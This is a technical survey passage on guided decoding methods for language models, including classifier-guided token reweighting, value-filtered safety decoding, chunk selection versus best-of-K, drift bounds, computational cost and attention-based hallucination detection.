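GeDi and DExperts both depend on language models trained for the attribute, which are scarce. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, searched Hugging Face, a public library of models, and found about 10,000 text classifiers but only 23 topic-conditioned language models. Their method, CAIF, accepts any text classifier. It scores the 100 most probable tokens and weights each by

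P(v | prefix) × P(c | prefix + v)^α

CAIF uses FUDGE's rule with an added exponent and a ready-made classifier. That classifier may not have been trained on unfinished texts, so its scores for them may be unreliable. CAIF still worked well for toxicity, probably because an insult is recognisable as soon as it appears. It would be riskier for an attribute like rhyme, which depends on how the line ends.

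To avoid toxic text, Sitdikov and colleagues weighted candidate tokens by p^α, where p is the classifier's probability of toxicity and α is negative, instead of the more obvious (1 − p)^α with a positive α. The two factors differ most among tokens that the classifier rates as fairly safe. If one candidate scores 1% for toxicity and another 10%, (1 − p)^5 favours the first by a factor of 1.6, while p^−5 favours it by a factor of 100,000. In their tests, the negative exponent removed more toxicity and gave lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

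CAIF's toxicity classifier was a BERT model, which processes text in both directions. Adding a token changes the vectors of all the earlier ones, so they can't be cached and the classifier must reprocess the whole prefix for every candidate. CAIF was about as fast as GeDi and DExperts for texts of up to 50 tokens, but became slower than both as texts grew longer.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) avoids the rereading by using a one-directional guide, GPT-2 small fine-tuned to predict a score between 0 and 1. Like the generator, the guide can cache its work on earlier tokens and process only the new token for each candidate. For a text of 100 tokens with 20 candidates per step, this reduces the number of token positions processed from 101,000 to 2,000. The training loss covers every prefix, so the guide also learns to score unfinished text. The software adds a multiple of the predicted reward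 to each candidate's logit, which gives the same exponential weighting as Controlled Decoding.

Even with a cache, the guide has to process every candidate. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Merge and Guide* that the extra computation is nearly k-fold for k candidates. Its effect on total computation depends on the guide's size, since the generator still runs only once per token.

### One guide for several objectives

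The cost multiplies again when users want several attributes in different proportions, such as mostly factual but also fairly complete answers. One solution is to run a separate model for each objective and combine their outputs, which takes a lot of memory. Xie and colleagues instead merge the models' weights before generation starts:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Each θᵢ holds the weights of a model trained for one objective, and the coefficients λᵢ depend on the user's preferences. The guides are value models, which estimate a value function, and merging combines several into one. Averaging the weights of neural networks can easily produce a useless model, but Xie and colleagues tested value models and found that they have linear mode connectivity, meaning that models on the straight line between two sets of weights still perform well.

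They prepared both explicit value models, which output a score, and implicit ones. An implicit value model can be the difference between the log-probabilities of a tuned and an untuned language model, much like the contrast in DExperts.

Xie and colleagues merge the generator as well as the guide. They argue that a guide steers some generators better than others, so they build a new generator for each set of preferences, then keep its weights fixed while it writes. The full method gave better trade-offs between objectives than earlier merging and decoding methods and followed users' preferences more closely. Because both components changed, this result does not show how much the merged guide contributes.

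### Control against fluency

Most of these methods have a setting for the strength of guidance. In its simplest form it is an exponent on the guide's score:

P(v | prefix) × P(a | prefix + v)^α

Bayes' theorem gives α = 1, and a perfect guide already succeeds every time at that value. A higher α only shifts probability towards beginnings from which the unguided generator would most often succeed. In the "Do you" example, α = 2 raises "prefer" from 0.46 to 0.67 and lowers "want" from 0.51 to 0.33, although many formal sentences begin with "Do you want". The scores also stop cancelling from one token to the next, so the output no longer follows P(X | a).

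Real guides make mistakes, and a higher exponent can compensate for weak or hesitant scores. Yang and Klein left the exponent at 1 for couplets and translation because other values depart from Bayes' theorem. Their topic experiment did have a strength setting, the number of listed words that the text supposedly had to contain. It multiplies the sum of the guide's log-probabilities, so it has the same effect as an exponent. They tested three values:

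| Strength | Related words per text | Perplexity | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.22 | 37.1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 38.6 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 40.7 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 56.5 | 0.74 |

Yang and Klein call the second column "success", but it is the average number of related words per text that are outside the given list. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds 0.10 words and about 2 points of perplexity, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds 0.17 words and nearly 16 points. The first increase therefore adds much less perplexity per word gained, although perplexity varied widely between texts at every strength.

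Low perplexity does not guarantee good writing. The method that ended up repeating Yang and Klein's word list had a perplexity of only 7.5 at its largest bonus, because repetition is easy to predict.

Strong guidance can also produce fluent text that makes no sense. Sitdikov and colleagues guided GPT-2 away from negative text after the opening "Her death was first". Without guidance, the continuation described a death ruled a suicide and later a homicide. With α = −10, it read "celebrated widely nationwide thanks to her remarkable accomplishments". With α = −5, the coroner in one continuation confirmed that she had survived. The classifier gave positive words high scores whether or not they made sense in a passage about a death.

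CAT-PAW addresses the trade-off by varying the guidance strength from position to position. Lorandi and Belz (2026) explain in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* that the method compares the generator's predictions with those of an attribute-specific distribution at each step, then strengthens or weakens the guidance according to the difference. In effect, the single exponent α becomes a separate value for each token.

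### Guiding only where it is needed

Another way to protect fluency is to guide only some tokens. Sitdikov and colleagues guided only when the next-token distribution had high entropy, meaning that its probability was spread over many tokens. When entropy is low, the next word is often nearly forced and adds little to the meaning. With a threshold that left about half the steps unguided, this method controlled toxicity almost as well as guidance at every step. Guiding every second token regardless of entropy did slightly worse, and it has the weakness that a toxic word can appear at any unguided step.

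Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, base the decision on the guide's score instead. Their concern is that reweighting alters replies that would have been safe anyway, and may make them less helpful or coherent. Value-filtered decoding removes every token whose value V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe, is below a threshold c. It rescales the rest:

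π(v) ∝ P(v | prefix) if V(prefix + v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

If the scores in the "Do you" example were safety values and the threshold were 0.3, "wanna" would be removed, and the probabilities of "want" and "prefer" would rise to 0.71 and 0.29. "Want" would still be 2.5 times as likely as "prefer", as in the unguided generator. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the generator's own among all distributions that give no probability to tokens below the threshold.

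With a perfect value function, the threshold also limits the number of needless interventions. Consider only replies that would end safely. Averaged over their possible next tokens, the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V) / V, stay the same from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. If a share p of the replies to a prompt is safe, the chance that a safe reply ever falls below the threshold is therefore at most

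[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.85 and c = 0.3, the bound is 7.6%. Learned values can break this guarantee, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using held-out safe replies. The measured rate of needless interventions then closely matched the chosen target.

The filter can also be less sensitive to errors in the guide. With Controlled Decoding at λ = 10, errors of 0.1 in the values can move up to 46% of the probability to other tokens. The filter's output changes only if an error moves a token's value across the threshold. The filter loses this advantage if many tokens have values close to the threshold.

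The guide is a small network that takes the generator's hidden states as input, as in PPLM, but it scores tokens without altering those states. The software draws several candidate tokens from the generator and accepts the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring one. A candidate's hidden state exists only after the generator has processed that candidate, so trying several requires extra computation in the generator.

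Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three sets of safety prompts, using generators from Mistral, Meta and Google. Its replies stayed closer to the unguided ones than those of three other guidance methods, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable or better. They also added random noise to the guide's scores. The table gives the share of harmless replies without noise and with the strongest noise:

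| Prompts | Unguided | Filter | Filter, noisy | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter won 14 of the 15 comparisons across all noise levels, but several margins are about as large as the statistical error. Controlled Decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, its weakest setting in the study. Since values lie between 0 and 1, this setting changes the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%.

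The filter ran at settings that allowed needless interventions in 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies on the three sets. The same Llama model also labelled the guide's training data and judged the results, so the guide may have learned some of that model's quirks.

### Can published scores be compared?

Sitdikov and colleagues compared CAIF with the earlier methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations of each with GPT-2 Large. The second column shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation:

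| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43.1% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 40.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 11.2% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 7.5% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, top 20 tokens | 6.4% | 20.2 |
| CAIF, top 20 tokens | 3.3% | 15.0 |

CAIF ranks first on both measures, but it sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens, while most other methods used top-p sampling. Restricting DExperts in the same way lowered its perplexity from 32.4 to 20.2. So although CAIF's text had lower perplexity than the unguided generator's, guidance may not have made it more fluent.

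Comparisons between papers are harder still, because the prompts and the classifiers used to score the results also differ. Lorandi and Belz reran 12 systems under common conditions. They began with 380 papers from a 2023 search and kept systems with public code and models. They added two systems that most of the selected papers used as baselines, and two prompted language models. They ran every system on prompts from the same four collections, with three random seeds and the system's original settings. They used three classifiers to score sentiment and topic, and the main score was the average across the three. FUDGE, CAIF and Reward-Augmented Decoding were not among the 12.

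Six systems had published scores on the same prompts, allowing eight comparisons between published and new scores. Five of the new scores were lower and three were higher. PPLM's sentiment score rose from 78.8% to 82.2%, and CAT-PAW's topic score rose from 49.1% to 76.5%. DExperts' sentiment score fell from 95.4% to 50.5%. The correlation between published and new scores was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

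That correlation depends heavily on DExperts, and is 0.74 across the other seven pairs. The DExperts result is also suspicious, because a system that ignored the requested sentiment would score about 50% when requests are split evenly between positive and negative. A fault in the rerun is at least as plausible as a badly inflated original score, especially since DExperts clearly reduced toxicity in Sitdikov and colleagues' tests.

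The choice of classifier alone can change a ranking. GeDi scored 97.6% on sentiment with one classifier, ahead of the fine-tuning method Prior CTG, but 81.0% with another, well behind it. Two fluency measures, perplexity and SLOR (which corrects for rare words), were also almost uncorrelated across the sentiment systems, mainly because some text from the prompted models had very poor perplexity scores.

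Not every comparison was fair, even under common conditions. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no word lists matching sport, business or world news, so their topic scores appear to cover only science and technology, where systems generally did best. The study also used no human raters.

GeDi's speed advantage over PPLM also varies. In the rerun, PPLM took 37.4 seconds per text for sentiment and GeDi took 2.8, so PPLM took about 13 times as long. For topics, it took less than 4 times as long. GeDi was steering a generator more than four times the size of PPLM's, so the earlier 30-fold advantage applies to one generator with one set of settings.

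With a simple instruction, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 90.7% on sentiment, close to GeDi's 91.2%, and took less time per text. On topics it scored only 55.6%, compared with 84.0% for GeDi. It also needed about 138 GB of memory, while GeDi needed about 9 GB. The prompted models in this comparison date from 2023, so prompting can probably do better now.

The rerun suggests that small differences between published scores are unreliable, including those between GeDi, DExperts and CAIF in the toxicity table. These three methods could rank differently with another classifier or sampling setting. The drop in toxicity from 43.1% without guidance to 11.2% or less with any of the three is better evidence that token-level guidance works, because it is much larger and all the methods steered the same generator on the same prompts.

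## What does sampling several chunks and keeping the best gain and cost?

Token-level methods mostly change the generator's next-token probabilities, whereas chunk selection leaves them unchanged and chooses among continuations sampled from the generator. In each round, the generator samples K continuations, or chunks, of M tokens each from the current prefix. The guide scores each chunk together with the prefix, and the software adds the highest-scoring chunk to the prefix and discards the rest. This repeats until the chosen chunk contains the end marker. Mudgal and colleagues proposed this as a second way to use the value function in Controlled Decoding, but it works with any guide that can score unfinished text.

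The selection step needs only samples, not logits, so it also works with a generator whose probabilities are unavailable, as long as the generator can continue a given text.

If M is as long as the whole text, there is only one round, and the method becomes best-of-K, which samples K complete answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike rejection sampling, best-of-K always stops after K attempts, even if none has the attribute.

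If M is 1, the guide acts at every token, as in FUDGE, and can use the same scores. The rule for choosing a token is different, though. FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by its score, while chunk selection draws K tokens and takes the one with the highest score. In the "Do you" example, the two rules give these probabilities:

| Next token | Generator's probability | Guide's score | FUDGE | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
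|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| wanna | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| prefer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

"Prefer" is selected whenever it is among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^K. As K grows, "prefer" is selected more often and "want" less often. The size of the scores no longer matters, only their order, so the last two columns would be the same if the guide gave "prefer" 0.41 instead of 0.90.

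*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a gentler rule, which draws one of the K candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a temperature. If the score is the logarithm of the guide's probability and T is 1, the output at M = 1 approaches FUDGE's distribution as K grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the intended and actual distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2T)) / K. With eight samples, the bound is 0.17 nats at T = 0.5 and 4.6 nats at T = 0.2, so stronger guidance (lower T) needs many more samples to get reliably close to the intended distribution.

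### How far the text can drift

Taking the best of K samples moves the output away from the generator's own distribution by at most

ln K − (K − 1)/K nats

We can derive this by ranking all possible chunks by score, so that a random sample has a rank u distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of K samples then has density K·u^(K−1). Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is the integral of K·u^(K−1) · ln(K·u^(K−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals the expression above. This value is exact if no two samples are ever identical or tied in score, and an upper bound otherwise. Earlier papers treated it as always exact.

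The limit on drift is 0.64 nats for K = 4, 1.20 for K = 8 and 1.84 for K = 16. Each round can add this much drift, so Mudgal and colleagues multiply the limit by the number of chunks. With K = 8, a 64-token answer in chunks of 8 takes eight rounds and can drift by up to 9.6 nats. Best-of-8 on whole answers generates the same number of tokens but can drift by at most 1.20 nats. A single round would need more than 40,000 samples for its limit to reach 9.6 nats.

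Chunk selection can therefore select much harder than best-of-K for the same amount of generated text. This helps if the guide is accurate, but otherwise it also favors the guide's mistakes more strongly. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because they expected significant overfitting beyond that limit, and the example above comes close to it.

The actual drift can be well below the limit, especially for short chunks. Suppose M is 1 and only two tokens can follow, each with probability 0.5. The better token is chosen unless all eight samples are the worse one, so the drift is 0.67 nats, a little over half the limit. If the next token is almost certain, all eight samples are usually identical and the drift is close to zero.

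### Fewer samples for the same score

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the generator and fine-tuned a copy of it as the guide. In their first experiment, the reward was the length of a reply in a Reddit conversation. Chunk selection with K = 6 gave about the same length and the same estimated drift as best-of-50. They report that chunk selection generally needs up to ten times fewer samples for the same reward.

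Chunk selection is probably unusually good at producing longer replies. A candidate that contains the end marker will normally lose to one that doesn't, so the reply tends to end early only if all six candidates contain the marker. Best-of-50 produces a long reply only if at least one of its 50 samples happened to keep going at every point.

The results for quality were more mixed. With a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, chunk selection substantially improved the replies, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, while token-level guidance hardly improved them. Chunk selection fell short of best-of-K, both on these replies and on summaries of Reddit posts. It matched best-of-K when the same guide, without retraining, steered a larger generator, PaLM 2-XS.

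Fine-tuning the generator first can further reduce the number of samples needed. Mudgal and colleagues applied the guide to a generator already fine-tuned with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With K = 8, this combination reached about the same balance of quality and drift as chunk selection alone with K = 32.

A more detailed comparison comes from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. Their method, RMOD, is chunk selection for several objectives at once. In each round, it puts more weight on whichever objective is doing worst and keeps the chunk with the highest weighted score. They used it to make Gemma-2-2B-it, a Google model with two billion parameters, both helpful and harmless. Replies had up to 256 tokens, so a chunk length of 256 amounts to best-of-K. The table gives the lower of the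 two rewards:

| Chunk length | K | Reward | Upper limit on drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

Selecting among K = 4 chunks of 16 tokens earned a higher reward than best-of-16 while generating a quarter as much text. At similar drift limits, however, best-of-16 earned more, with a reward of 0.80 at 3.0 nats compared with 0.68 at 2.9 nats for chunk selection with K = 2. The 3.0 nats looks too high, since the formula gives only 1.84 nats for one round of 16 samples. If so, choosing among whole replies did even better for its drift than the table suggests.

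Some of the gain in reward may also be specific to the reward models. Son and colleagues had GPT-4o score replies to 1,024 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted a win when a reply's lower score beat the lower score of an unguided reply. RMOD with K = 16 won 59.1% of the time. Best-of-16 won between 51.1% and 58.5%, depending on which reward it used for selection. RMOD had a large lead in reward, but its lead in win rate over the best of these versions is well within the statistical error. The version that, like RMOD, aimed to raise the lower of the two rewards did worse with 16 samples than with 8, which Son and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the harmlessness reward model.

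### How long should a chunk be?

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a simple model in which short chunks have a large advantage. Each token has a score between 0 and 1, a text's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and the generator draws every token independently from the same distribution.

Suppose that half of all tokens are good, with a score of 1, and the rest score 0. The aim is a text in which 75% of the tokens are good. With M = 1, taking the better of two samples is enough, because both are bad only a quarter of the time. With longer chunks, the generator has to produce a whole chunk that is unusually good by chance:

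| Chunk length | Average number of samples until a chunk is at least 75% good |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 26 |
| 32 | 286 |
| 64 | about 25,900 |

For a text of 64 tokens, selecting token by token generates 128 tokens in total, selecting chunks of 8 generates about 440, and selecting among whole texts generates about 1.7 million. Longer chunks need more samples because their good and bad tokens average out, by the law of large numbers, so nearly all of them have almost the same score. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a chunk of m tokens beats the average by ε is at most e^(−2mε²), so the number of samples needed to find one grows exponentially with chunk length.

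*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* acknowledges that neither assumption holds for a language model. Real tokens depend on one another, and the quality of a text is rarely an average over its words. In the couplet that ended "That's pretty clear", "pretty" was useful only because of the word after it. The paper's model also assumes that each token's score is available immediately and without error, and it leaves out the computation needed for scoring, which the paper notes can be prohibitive if a compute-heavy guide has to run at every token.

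Longer chunks give the guide more text to score. A summary that has only reached "earning an estimated $" contains no claim yet to check against the article. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a reward model's score for an unfinished reply predicted its score for the finished one. Across 50 prompts, the correlation rose steadily from the first chunk to the fourth.

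The best chunk length depends on the task. Son and colleagues found that RMOD's win rate in their helpfulness and harmlessness experiment rose as chunks shrank from 256 tokens to 64 and then 16. On UltraFeedback, a more varied set of instructions with five objectives, they tried lengths from 4 to 128 and found the largest gains at 16 and 32. They suggest that with very short chunks, the guide may not predict the differences between candidates well.

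For long mathematical reasoning, the best chunks were far longer. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested chunk lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. Chunks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three sampling budgets, and accuracy fell with shorter ones. Their search keeps several partial solutions at a time, so the result may not apply exactly to plain chunk selection.

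Mudgal and colleagues also found that longer chunks were better, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tested, whereas Son and colleagues' first experiment favoured the shortest. These results are compatible because Son and colleagues looked only at win rate, and shorter chunks mean more rounds of selection. Mudgal and colleagues compared win rates at equal drift, so the drift added by each extra round counted against shorter chunks.

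In the simple model, the best trade-off between reward and drift is the same at every chunk length, so any advantage for long chunks at equal drift must come from something the model leaves out. One possible source is error in the guide. If eight short continuations are almost equally good, the choice depends largely on the guide's errors, and the text drifts without improving. Mudgal and colleagues' experiment on length fits this explanation. They compared a guide trained as in FUDGE with one trained on the average score a token later. Both did well at token-level guidance, but the FUDGE-trained guide made noisier predictions and did much worse at chunk selection. The other possible source is their measure of drift, the upper limit, which overstates drift most for short chunks.

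### Counting the work

For an answer of 64 tokens with K = 8 and M = 8, there are eight rounds, and in each the generator writes eight candidates of eight tokens. That makes 512 generated tokens, of which the software discards 448. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens discarded | Sequential generator steps | Guide evaluations | Tokens before the user can see any text |
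|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| FUDGE, 200 candidates | 64 | 0 | 64 | 12,800 | 1 |
| Chunk selection, K = 8, M = 8 | 512 | 448 | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| Best-of-8 | 512 | 448 | 64 | 8 | 64 |

FUDGE needs much less total computation than chunk selection. The layers of its LSTM guide have only about two million weights, so if the software saves the LSTM's state for the prefix, all 12,800 evaluations together take about as much arithmetic as producing four tokens with a seven-billion-parameter generator. Chunk selection requires that generator to produce 448 extra tokens.

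A large guide shifts the balance toward chunk selection. The guide has to process 12,800 candidate tokens in FUDGE but only 512 in chunk selection, provided that it caches the prefix, and it can process all the tokens of a chunk at once. A guide with billions of parameters can therefore be practical for scoring chunks, even though running it on every candidate token would take a great deal of compute.

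Latency, the time a user waits, depends mainly on the number of sequential steps. A graphics processor can extend all eight candidates in the same pass, so the answer still takes 64 steps. When a processor generates a single text, it spends most of each step loading the model's weights from memory. Eight candidates can share that loading, so a step for eight takes much less than eight times as long as it would for one. On a busy server, though, other users' requests already fill the passes, and generating tokens that are later discarded takes capacity away from those requests.

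Chunk selection also lets the user start reading a long answer while the model is still writing it. The first eight tokens are final after the first round, while best-of-8 cannot show anything until it has compared complete answers. Mudgal and colleagues regard this as one of chunk selection's two main advantages over best-of-K, along with needing a smaller K.

Sampling several chunks also uses more memory, and how much more depends on whether the branches share the article's cache. LLaMA-2-7B caches two vectors of 4,096 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or about half a megabyte per token at two bytes per number. An article of 1,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte. If the eight branches share that cache, their 64 new tokens in total add only about 34 megabytes, most of which the software can free after each round. If the software instead copies the article's cache for every branch,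 the total rises to about four gigabytes.

### Measured running times

Son and colleagues timed both methods on a single A100 graphics card, with K = 16 and chunks of 16 tokens:

| Method | Seconds per 100 tokens of output |
|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.32 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.0 |
| Chunk selection | 3.14 |
| RMOD | 3.28 |

Best-of-16 generated 16 times as much text as the unguided model but took only about three times as long, because it generated the samples in parallel. Chunk selection took three times as long as best-of-16, even though it generated about as much text. The extra time probably comes from stopping every 16 tokens to run the guide and reorganise the branches, but the timings are not broken down. There is also no timing for K = 4, the setting that beat best-of-16 on reward, so we don't know whether it was also faster.

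Lookback Lens Guided Decoding is slow enough for a user to notice. Chuang and colleagues reported 20 to 30 seconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter generator and 40 to 60 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter one, on 2024 hardware.

Running the guide less often can save a good deal of time even without chunk selection. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared guiding every token with guiding only every second or fourth token and letting the generator write the tokens in between without guidance. Guiding every token took 2.7 times as long as guiding every fourth token for summaries and 4.4 times for dialogue. Running the guide a quarter as often can make decoding at most 4 times faster, so something else, such as the length of the replies, must also have affected the dialogue figure. Less frequent guidance achieved about the same reward, or slightly more,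 for the same drift.

Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring in Value-Guided Search takes well under 1% of the computation. For a 16,384-token answer in four chunks, they count 12 billion operations for the value model and 49.1 trillion for their smallest generator, or 0.024%, though both models have about 1.5 billion parameters. The value model's count covers only one token per chunk, but the model has to process all 4,096 tokens before it can score a chunk. If those tokens were counted, the value model would do roughly as much arithmetic as the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and about a tenth as much as one with 14 billion parameters. Scoring adds much less waiting time than this suggests, because the value model can process a chunk's tokens in parallel.

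A developer can also do most of the extra computation once instead of repeating it for every reply. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their generator on RMOD's replies to 16,000 prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the tuned model won 57.9% of the time, close to RMOD's 59.1%, and it took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, the same as unguided decoding. But fine-tuning gives up the main convenience of a guide, because a new attribute or a different balance of objectives requires another round of training.

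### Spending more samples on some chunks

Plain chunk selection samples the same number of candidates, K, in every round. Quamar and colleagues argue that the opening of a reply often matters more than the rest. If someone asks how to hack a computer, for example, the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses or explains. Their method, AdaSearch, therefore varies K according to a schedule. It can divide 12 samples over four chunks as 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each time. The developer sets this schedule in advance, so despite its name, AdaSearch does not adapt to the text being generated.

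AdaSearch was tested with a decaying schedule on eight models and four sets of prompts: two on harmlessness, one on positive film reviews and one on school mathematics. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was better than an unguided one. With equal computation, AdaSearch had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Pythia-6.9B on mathematics, where AdaSearch won 19.1% of the time and best-of-30 won 21.7%. For Mistral-7B on mathematics, AdaSearch beat the unguided replies 77.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30.

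Those comparisons test chunk selection and the schedule together. To isolate the schedule, Quamar and colleagues also compared decaying, uniform and growing schedules. With DeepSeek-7B as the generator, the average rewards were:

| Task | Best-of-K | Decaying | Uniform | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Positive reviews | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

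The differences are small, and on harmlessness the growing schedule did better than the uniform one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the opening matters most. The evidence is more consistent for a version that keeps several partial replies. Across four models, its win rates on harmlessness were 79% to 86% with a decaying schedule, 76% to 83% with a uniform one and 73% to 78% with a growing one. The decaying schedule had the highest win rate for every model, beating the uniform one by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

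Quamar and colleagues explain the advantage by the spread of the scores. On 50 prompts, the variance between candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first chunk to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth, so the choice matters most at the start. A rough calculation suggests that the spread is only part of the explanation. If the scores are normally distributed, a single sample brings no gain, while the best of two beats the average by 0.56 standard deviations, the best of three by 0.85 and the best of six by 1.27. Because extra samples bring diminishing returns, the 6-3-2-1 schedule would gain slightly less in total than three samples each time, given the measured variances. Any real advantage of such a steep schedule therefore has to come from something else, such as a good opening that improves the later candidates.

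Very steep schedules also did worse in practice. The best results came when each chunk received 40% to 60% as many samples as the one before. The right schedule will also vary by task. Quamar and colleagues point out that a story may depend on a late twist, and a program on its final return statement.

### Early commitments and missing candidates

Plain chunk selection cannot undo a bad choice, because every later candidate continues from the selected chunk. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at a time. Liu and colleagues keep B partial texts, sample B continuations of each and retain the best B of the resulting B² candidates. Wang and colleagues keep half as many partial solutions as they have samples and try two continuations of each. This worked better than plain chunk selection at every budget they tested. They suggest that the candidates in plain chunk selection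 are too similar because they all share one prefix.

To test whether the guide's choices mattered, they also ran the same search with randomly chosen chunks, and accuracy was lower at every budget. With 256 samples per problem, the guided search, which ended with a majority vote weighted by the guide's scores, solved 45.7% of the problems from four mathematics competitions. A weighted vote over solutions sampled whole reached 43.2%, and a plain majority vote reached 39.7%. When the guided search returned its single highest-scoring solution instead of taking a vote, it had no clear advantage over best-of-K.

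None of these methods can choose a continuation that the generator never sampled. If a suitable chunk has a probability of 1%, it appears among eight samples only 7.7% of the time. Otherwise, the software keeps the best of eight unsuitable chunks. Token-level reweighting can do better when the suitable continuation begins with a single rare token. If that token has a probability of 1% and a score of 0.99, and every other token scores 0.01, FUDGE raises the rare token's probability to 50%, provided it is among the 200 candidates.

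Sampling settings can make the problem worse. In the Beyoncé summary example, top-p sampling removed "2.4", so no value of K would have brought it back. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods have a similar limit and cannot find good answers entirely outside what the generator typically writes.

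## Why can a classifier that reads attention not choose a single token?

A generator computes its attention weights before the software picks the next token. A classifier that reads only those weights therefore gives every candidate token the same score, which cannot change the choice. Lookback Lens is such a classifier, so Lookback Lens Guided Decoding selects chunks of eight tokens instead of reweighting single tokens.

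### One ratio per head

Chuang and colleagues began with a hypothesis: contextual hallucinations depend on how much a model attends to the supplied document compared with its own output. To measure this, they take one attention head at the step that produces token t of the answer. Its row of weights covers the N tokens of the context and the t − 1 tokens generated so far. Two averages summarise the row:

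A(context) = (sum of the weights on the context tokens) / N

A(new) = (sum of the weights on the generated tokens) / (t − 1)

The lookback ratio combines them:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A ratio of 0.5 means that the average context token and the average generated token receive equal attention. Near 1, the average context token receives far more, and near 0, the average generated token does. The first token of an answer has no generated text before it to average over, so *LEMON*, which uses Lookback Lens as a baseline, sets A(new) to zero there. Every head then has a ratio of 1, so the ratios at the first token provide no information.

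"Context" here means the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the user's question. *AggTruth* (2025), which presents a rival detector, suggests that the lookback ratio may be less robust when those change. A head that gives 50% of its attention to the instructions and 10% to the article has the same ratio as one that gives 10% to the instructions and 50% to the article, although only the second draws mainly on the article.

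### Why the ratio grows with the answer

Suppose the context has 1,000 tokens and a head always gives it 60% of its attention. The other 40% goes to the generated text, which gets longer at every step:

| Tokens generated | Mean per context token | Mean per generated token | Lookback ratio | Context share if attention were uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 95% |
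| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 91% |
| 200 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 83% |

The head's behaviour, measured by its context share, has not changed, but its ratio has risen almost eightfold. With m for the context share and g for the number of generated tokens, the definition rearranges to

ratio / (1 − ratio) = m / (1 − m) × g / N

so the odds of the ratio are the odds of the context share multiplied by g/N. Doubling the length of the answer doubles these odds, and doubling the length of the document halves them.

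Dividing by the number of tokens causes this. If the formula used sums instead of averages, the ratio would equal the context share, which is 0.6 in every row of the table. But the context share also changes with length. For a head with perfectly uniform attention, the share would fall from 98% to 83% (last column), while the lookback ratio would stay at 0.5. Averaging removes the effect of length for a head that spreads its attention evenly, but introduces one for a head that divides its attention in fixed proportions. Real heads may do either or neither.

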